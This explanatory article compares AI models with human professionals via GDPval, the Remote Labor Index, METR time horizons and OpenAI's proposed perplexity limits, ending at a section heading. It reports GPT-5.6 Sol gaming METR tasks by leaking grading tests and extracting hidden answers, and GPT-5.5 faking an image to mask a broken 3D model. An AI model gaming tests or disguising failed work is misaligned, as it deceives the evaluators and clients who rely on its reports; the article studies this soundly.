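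The comparison with people is also less clear than a score of 97.6% suggests. The mathematicians who wrote the Tier 4 problems could together answer all of them except those whose answers they got wrong, but each worked in their own specialty, often for weeks. Most of the 41 problems would be in fields unfamiliar to any single mathematician, who would probably do far worse than Astra in any reasonable time. That supports a claim that Astra beats any one mathematician at short-answer problems across many fields, but mathematicians mostly get paid for other work, such as finding questions worth asking and writing proofs that others can follow.

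## Comparisons with professionals at paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so one obvious test is to give models professionals' paid tasks and compare the results. OpenAI built such a test, GDPval, and by February 2026 graders preferred the best model's work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole freelance projects, and the best model in October 2026 produced acceptable work for only 21% of them. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability at software tasks by how many hours the tasks take humans, but its tasks are now too easy to measure recent models.

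### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total pay, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to decide which tasks counted as digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must write a quote for a customer. The model gets a price list, must look up international health standards on the web, and delivers an Excel file.

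OpenAI reports results for a public subset of 220 tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation sees the request and the reference files, and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. A model attempts every task three times and three people grade each attempt, so there are nine comparisons per task. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the professional's.

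The labels were hidden, but graders may still have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%, so graders still preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". The results support this narrow claim about finished work. OpenAI is also more credible because a competitor's model won.

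By February 2026 the top GDPval score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. GPT-5.2 Pro achieved it by winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, each side would win 43% and the model would score 57%, well below GPT-5.2 Pro's score. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

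The prompts for all 220 graded tasks have been public since 2025, so developers could have prepared their models for them. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork and bought past projects from them for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of what they collected, added some work from other sources, and ended up with 240 projects.

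Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One brief calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. Another calls for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

Three evaluators compare the model's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote. They accept the model's work only if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects accepted.

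Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work was bad, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six had cost $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total for all the projects, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap ones. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos were far too short, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

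About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. On the October 2026 leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were effectively tied at 21.25% (51 projects) and 20.83% (50 projects).

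Some of the increase since 2025 comes from a better harness. Models now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent checks the work like a demanding client and sends it back for changes.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would have made the test much cheaper. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its actual 3D model was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still bad at operating 3D software. The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the same order as the human evaluators did, so it may be useful for tracking progress.

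### Why GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one test and 2.5% on the other

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the model completed 2.5% of RLI projects at its medium setting. The difference in settings probably explains very little of such a large gap.

The kind of work probably explains most of the difference between the GDPval and RLI results. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are usually text or Microsoft Office files. RLI favours projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. A language model can write a price quote directly, but to make an animation it has to operate graphics software, watch the result and notice what looks wrong. The few projects that models completed in 2025 fit this explanation, because they included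 written reports, charts made with code, logos and simple audio editing.

GDPval graders compare a model's report with a professional's, so a flawed report can win if the professional's is worse. A grader who sees little difference may choose the model's about half the time, and graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. Work that is slightly worse than a professional's can therefore score just a little below 50%.

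RLI penalizes a single serious fault more heavily. If a client needs all ten parts of a project to be right, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each part right independently of the others, only about 35% of its attempts will succeed.

The harness explains some of the gap in the first results. Brand and Burnham report that models originally had only an hour per project and little useful software. But Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety fixed much of this before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

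Within RLI, models do not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, and may do slightly better. These newer results make project length a less convincing explanation for the low scores. Brand and Burnham give it as one reason, since RLI's projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, is still too hard for models, while they can do coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

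The GDPval and RLI scores are compatible. GDPval is more relevant to someone who wants a draft report, and RLI to someone who wants to order an animated advertisement and pay on delivery. A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks instead of jumping ahead on a few. But it included only text tasks that language models could attempt, so it provides little evidence about the work on which the models tested in RLI fail.

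### How METR turns human hours into a score

In software, a task's length is a much better guide to its difficulty. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses task length to measure AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

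METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours.

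A model then tries each task six times, and a computer marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and b that best match the results.

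Take an invented model that makes 50 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Human time | Successful attempts | Success rate | Curve with h = 4 hours and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 of 50 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 40 of 50 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10 of 50 | 20% | 20% |

For a one-hour task, t/h is 1/4, so the curve gives 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is four hours. The 80% horizon, found the same way, is one hour. A headline giving either figure as this model's horizon would be accurate.

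Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. On the example curve, the model reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 2.4 minutes, but the curve may be wrong that far from its middle. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which the chance of success halves with each fixed increase in the time a task takes a human. With a half-life of four hours, the 80% horizon would be 77 minutes and the 99% horizon about 3.5 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

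A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon in length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when the model had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

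Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a 180-fold increase that amounts to a doubling about every five months.

Outsiders can check the calculations because METR publishes its data and analysis code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduced the chart from METR's results on 228 tasks. It found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

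### Models that have outgrown the tasks

Lee's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still only about one in seven of its tasks. A month later, METR (2026) described the larger set in a progress report as "now nearly saturated".

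In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model had therefore reached the top of the range METR could measure reliably, but METR could not determine how far above that range it was.

The human times are also less certain than they look on the chart. METR has no reliable completion times for some tasks and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks instead. Timing people on a two-day task means paying several professionals for two days each, and some of them will fail. Reliable human times are therefore hardest to get for long tasks, where METR needs them most.

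GPT-5.6 Sol then exposed another problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

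| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer, who can't use a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so the method's estimate of 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated avoids assuming that it couldn't do those tasks, but leaves no data for several long ones. The resulting interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

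METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from OpenAI's other results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. It is unclear whether METR has since measured a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra or any newer model.

### What makes a human baseline fair

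A fair comparison needs enough suitable people, working under conditions similar to the model's. Wei and colleagues published a general checklist for reporting human baselines in 2025. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the organisers recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI test. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why.

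| Measure | People | Their conditions | The model's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | professionals with at least 4 years' experience | a task from their own occupation, about 7 hours on average | the same request and files; web search and code tools for OpenAI's models |
| RLI | freelancers with an average of 2,341 hours worked on Upwork | mostly past projects for clients, about 29 hours on average | the brief and files, up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 or $150 (2026 tests) |
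| METR | professionals with about 5 years' experience | generally the same instructions and tools as the model, working as fast as possible | six attempts per task, with limits on time and text |

Sampling is a weakness of METR's baseline. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its own peers. METR says most of the people it hired attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If typical programmers are slower than these people, the same tasks would count as longer and every model's horizon would go up. This would change claims such as "this model can do 12 hours of human work", though the trend over time might hardly change.

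METR also leaves out people who fail, as ARC-AGI-3 does in its human baseline. If four out of ten programmers finish a task in about eight hours and the rest give up, METR records the task as taking eight hours. A model that succeeds half the time would be more reliable than these programmers, but the chart doesn't show this.

METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might finish in a fraction of the time. METR acknowledges that its human times are therefore probably too long for experts doing equivalent work in their normal jobs, which makes the models look better.

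Pay and deadlines also affect how people work. A freelancer with a paying client has good reason to produce polished work, while METR's contractors know that speed matters. RLI's freelancers reported their own hours and may have misremembered them, though Brand and Burnham found that these hours matched the prices fairly well. Freelancers may also have sold RLI the projects they were proudest of, which would make the standard higher than their usual work.

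Unequal conditions can favour either the model or the professional. RLI's models work on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they have to use free alternatives. A professional who had to switch programs for a test would probably do worse too. But a model may also get several attempts. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-5, but not the human experts, better instructions to check for mistakes and had it produce four versions of its work and pick the best. Together, these changes increased its win rate by about five percentage points.

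### Better work, whole jobs and greater intelligence

If a grader prefers a model's price quote to an account manager's, the result shows that the model did better work on that task. It doesn't show that the model could replace the account manager, who also has to find out what the customer needs, negotiate, and deal with late deliveries. It also doesn't show that the model is more intelligent, because the comparison doesn't test whether the model could learn a completely different job, as the account manager might.

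GDPval supports only the claim about better work. It leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each request contains the full context, and OpenAI found that models did worse when given less. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that an expert can save time and money by trying a model first and doing the work themselves if the result isn't good enough. That would make the model a useful tool, but the expert would still need to be able to judge the work and do it.

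METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly about software, they come with clear instructions, and a computer can score them. AI performance fell substantially when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests.

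RLI comes closer to testing whole jobs because the model has to deliver a complete project, but it excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires working with a client or a team. Its success rates alone aren't enough to judge economic value. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects, which would be worth $24,000 at the average price. If it had spent its full $150 budget on every project, the total cost would have been $36,000, though many attempts cost less than the limit. A client could therefore lose money by trying it on everything, even before paying someone to check the results, but could save a lot by using it only for the kinds of project it usually gets right.

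GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed professionals in 60% of GDPval comparisons, but winning "most" comparisons does not show that it met the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. The 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of total US wages, and the test covers only the self-contained parts of those jobs. The Charter also requires a "highly autonomous" system. Completing whole projects is better evidence of autonomy, and Astra succeeded at that about one time in five.

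A system that did most paid work better than people might still not be more intelligent than they are. Mazeika and colleagues use the example of human calculators, who did arithmetic for a living until electronic calculators took over the whole job, but who could retrain for other jobs as the machines could not. Similarly, a model that developers had trained separately for many occupations would have little intelligence by Chollet's definition if it could not learn a new job by itself.

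Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been tuned to those particular tasks, would probably have many of the general mental skills that people use to learn new jobs. That seems reasonable, because developers would struggle to tune an AI separately for earbud animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and thousands of other projects. A high RLI score would therefore be better evidence of general intelligence than a long time horizon in software. To test this directly, evaluators could give the model a kind of job that did not exist when it was trained and see whether it learns the work as quickly as a new employee.

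## OpenAI's proposal to measure intelligence by perplexity

METR's tasks and many benchmarks are now too easy to measure the best models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post from 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that AI companies should also compare their models by perplexity, which requires no tasks and measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Eight days later, in their essay on keeping people in control, Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with other people, OpenAI's perplexity scores compare its models only with each other. People were already worse than small language models at this kind of prediction in 2022.

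### The limits OpenAI wants

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Chain-of-thought monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes him giving a successor to them as an example of a sufficient advance. He expects today's safety checks to become less reliable as models get better at noticing that someone is testing them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also thinks AI could speed up pretraining research as soon as 2027, probably too fast for safety work to keep up. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that Altman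 backed the proposal.

In the later essay, OpenAI proposes two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, but these can change as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Second, a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

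So far, OpenAI has proposed a unit of measurement, but neither document gives a number for the first limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki also didn't say when the limit should start. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay leaves out who would check that companies comply and what would happen to one that didn't.

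### How to calculate perplexity

Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The calculation uses only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a guide to free software for running models, describes the result as the average negative log-likelihood per token. In symbols,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

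where N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. L has two names, cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity.

Take a short piece of computer code with four tokens, and an invented model that predicts them like this:

| Correct token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 80% | 0.22 |
| total | 50% | 0.69 |
| / | 25% | 1.39 |
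| count | 40% | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 3.22. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 0.805, and e to the power of 0.805 gives a perplexity of about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. One divided by 2.24 is about 45%, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens.

This average is a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities), so one confident mistake lowers it a lot. If the model had given the division sign a probability of 1% instead of 25%, the average would have fallen to 20% and the perplexity risen to 5.

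### What OpenAI's scores mean

OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, and converting it to a probability requires knowing the base of the logarithm. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 21* (Thomas, 2025) explains that PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, uses natural logarithms, so the table below does too.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
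|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| the model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| the range where Pachocki expects more new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

If OpenAI used base 2 instead of natural logarithms, the order would be the same but the percentages would be higher, from 50% for GPT-3.5 to 62% for the model at the bottom of the table. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scores ten percentage points lower than a model that answered open questions in mathematics.

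The text in this test is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of its training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki chose these figures because the company relies on them most, and he admitted that predicting code is a poor measure of how capable early models like GPT-2 were overall. Code is a reasonable choice for a company that wants to automate programming, but a model that improved only at medicine or at writing novels might get nearly the same "model IQ" as before.

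### The case for a single number

Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that post-training mainly brings out abilities that are already there. During pretraining, a model has to predict the next token in proofs, arguments and programs. It can get some tokens right by guessing common words, but to do much better it has to learn how the proofs and programs work.

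He calls the pretrained model a compressor, which is literally accurate because a good predictor can be used to store a file in less space, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The four-token example would take about 1.16 bits per token. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports on tufazip, a program that does this with a small language model but needs about a week and two expensive chips.

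Perplexity also stays useful for longer than a benchmark. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but OpenAI could keep using perplexity without writing harder questions. As perplexity fell, new abilities appeared. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics.

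This record is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only a few models, and OpenAI also improved its post-training over the same years. The best evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and the run of important results started after it switched to the model at about 0.76. But that model may also have had better post-training.

Unlike the computing thresholds in the Sanders and Casar bill, perplexity would register gains from better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee known online as Tenobrus, who makes this argument in a personal capacity but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Pachocki notes that the measure would also work regardless of how much of the research AI systems were doing themselves.

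### Nobody knew what would appear at 0.76

People don't know even roughly what a model at a given perplexity score can do, which weakens the case for a limit on perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki had said much the same in the post. He expects more "transformative" abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

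This makes it hard to justify one limit over another. Someone who proposed stopping at 0.70 could not name an ability that a model at 0.72 lacks and one at 0.68 has. But the same ignorance is also a reason to have some perplexity limit. A test of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers its designers thought of, whereas a perplexity limit could stop a developer before its model gains a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw.

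The lowest possible score on the scale is also unknown, which is one of four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists and Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. No model can reach zero, because some tokens are unpredictable. If programmers call a variable "total" half the time and "sum" the other half, even a perfect predictor can do no better than 50% on that token. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects ever smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score, so the same step on the graph could represent very different gains in intelligence in 2023 and 2027.

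### Longer tokens give worse scores

Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, and companies use different software, called tokenisers, to divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a whole file equally well, each with a total loss of 240. One company's tokeniser cuts the file into 300 tokens, so its model has an average loss of 0.80. The other's cuts it into 250 longer tokens, so its model has an average loss of 0.96. The difference of 0.16 comes from the tokenisers, not the models' ability, and is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematics model.

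AI companies could easily fix this part by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text, much as competitions for compression programs compare the size of the compressed file.

Differences in training data are harder to deal with. OpenAI's models may be good at predicting OpenAI's code partly because they trained on similar code, and a Google model might do better on Google's. Even a neutral text would favour some company's model. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised reporting a single perplexity figure for a large mixed body of text in *Paloma*, and built a benchmark that breaks the result down by hundreds of domains. A company could use a similar breakdown to show where its model had improved. Pachocki acknowledges that comparison between companies is a weakness, but says developers can find methods that transfer once they agree to be open about their scores.

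Agreement might be harder to keep once the limits had consequences. Companies normally want low perplexity, but a company close to a limit would want to report a higher figure. It could switch to longer tokens, train on less of the kind of text in the test, or put more effort into post-training, which the measure leaves out.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published perplexity scores, because they would need the company's models as they were before post-training and the private code they were tested on. Nobody else has reproduced the scores, so OpenAI's own report is the only source for them. By contrast, anyone can calculate the perplexity of GPT-2 on public text, since its weights are free to download and Hugging Face's guide includes the code.

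### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Scores started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and then improved a great deal.

Few people who used both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would call them equally intelligent. On the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which came out a few months before GPT-5.2, scored 57%. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which draws on many more tests, GPT-5.2 scores about 28 points higher than GPT-4.

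The index combines roughly 40 benchmarks. No single benchmark could cover the whole period, because the old ones are too easy for new models and the new ones are too hard for old models. But many models took tests from both groups, so their results connect the two. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

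*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores for all models and benchmarks at once. On a hypothetical benchmark with *a* = 0.1 and a difficulty halfway between the capabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, GPT-4 would be 14 points below the difficulty and score about 20%, while GPT-5.2 would be 14 points above it and score about 80%.

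The size of a point on the index is arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 28 points is 1.4 times the gap between those two. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. This also applies to perplexity and to the index, though a gap of 28 points on the index is still far too large to confuse with a tie.

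Both measurements could be right, because perplexity measures the model after pretraining and the index measures the finished product, which can reason at length before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI also used less computing power for pretraining for a while. GPT-5's pretraining used less than GPT-4.5's, according to an Epoch estimate cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

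Pachocki could reply that GPT-5.2's abilities were already latent in GPT-4 and that OpenAI only learned later how to bring them out. Only OpenAI could test this, by giving the original GPT-4 the post-training that GPT-5.2 received and measuring how close it gets to GPT-5.2. If GPT-4 caught up, perplexity would be a good measure of a model's potential, but still a poor measure of what the model can do at release, which matters more for safety.

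The problem is serious for a limit based on perplexity. If all developers had promised in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have kept that promise and still released GPT-5.2. Pachocki's proposal also includes "other measurements", which would presumably have shown the difference between the two models. But the limit would then have depended on those measurements, and they would be benchmarks of the kind that perplexity was supposed to outlast.

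The flat part of the curve may also be partly an illusion. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data.

The tokeniser is one possible cause. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores for this. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91, which is worse than GPT-3.5. The change could therefore hide real progress. If it did, corrected scores would be closer to Epoch's index, but the published graph would not yet be good enough for setting limits.

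### People would score badly

Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", so their measure needs a score for people. Shlegeris and colleagues tried to find one in 2022. Their paper, *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, describes two experiments with text from the web. In the first, people read a passage and guessed the next token, and the researchers counted how often the guesses were right.

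Perplexity was harder to measure, because nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. So in the second experiment, people saw two candidates, one of which was the real next token, and said how likely each was to be correct. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity from these answers. In both experiments, people did worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which was far below human level at answering questions and writing programs.

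The participants had little practice, and training would probably have helped them. Even so, the result makes sense, because a reader can understand a story perfectly without knowing whether the next word will be "big" or "large". Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every detail of the wording, but people read for the meaning and rarely have a reason to care about the exact word.

Perplexity seems useful for comparing language models that developers built in similar ways, but not for comparing a model with a person. If it measured intelligence on a scale that included people, AI would have been superhuman before most of the public had heard of it, and almost nobody believes it was. No one seems to have tested how well programmers predict OpenAI's code, but they would probably lose to language models there too.

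Epoch's index has no entry for people either, and adding one would require the same group of people to take dozens of benchmarks. The result would depend on the group. University students would score far lower than a team with a specialist for each subject, so a limit of "20 points above humans" would be much lower if it were based on the students' score.

OpenAI could instead try to link perplexity to human performance by recording the perplexity at which its models first beat a stated group of people at a stated set of tasks. A company could then say, for example, that models below 0.80 usually outperform professional programmers at finding security flaws. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have had to share one entry in that record, despite the gap between their scores on human tests. OpenAI would also have to update the record every time post-training improved, by comparing models directly with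 people, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do.

### Responses from other companies and METR

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, welcomed the disclosure and hopes other companies will follow. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around in many possible schemes for slowing AI development. Her endorsement is narrower than OpenAI's because she was discussing the pace of development, not IQ.

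PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief says companies' scores are not directly comparable. Both points are correct, and Pachocki includes the second in his own list of the measure's weaknesses. These may be general remarks about perplexity rather than replies to him, so it is unclear whether Google has taken a position on his proposal.

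Anthropic has not publicly accepted the measure or published its own scores, as far as reports up to early December show. Mowshowitz writes that the company has said it prefers tests of capabilities, and criticises it for not naming a concrete alternative. Amodei's legislative proposals of 30 November would allow training to be blocked when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie* reports that he has also accepted that AI systems that design their own successors may need limits, but did not say where to set them.

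Anthropic may well have comparable numbers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, said he had no private information but strongly suspects that they appear in the unredacted version of a METR report on the company, because perplexity is such an obvious thing for METR to check.

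## Mathematical results from a model that outsiders cannot use

Open problems in mathematics, unlike perplexity, don't seem to need a human score for comparison, because no person has solved them. On 8 September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems. Four weeks later it published 722 more manuscripts. The work came from a model that OpenAI has not released, so outsiders can check the proofs but can't rerun the process that produced them.

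### The Navier-Stokes claim

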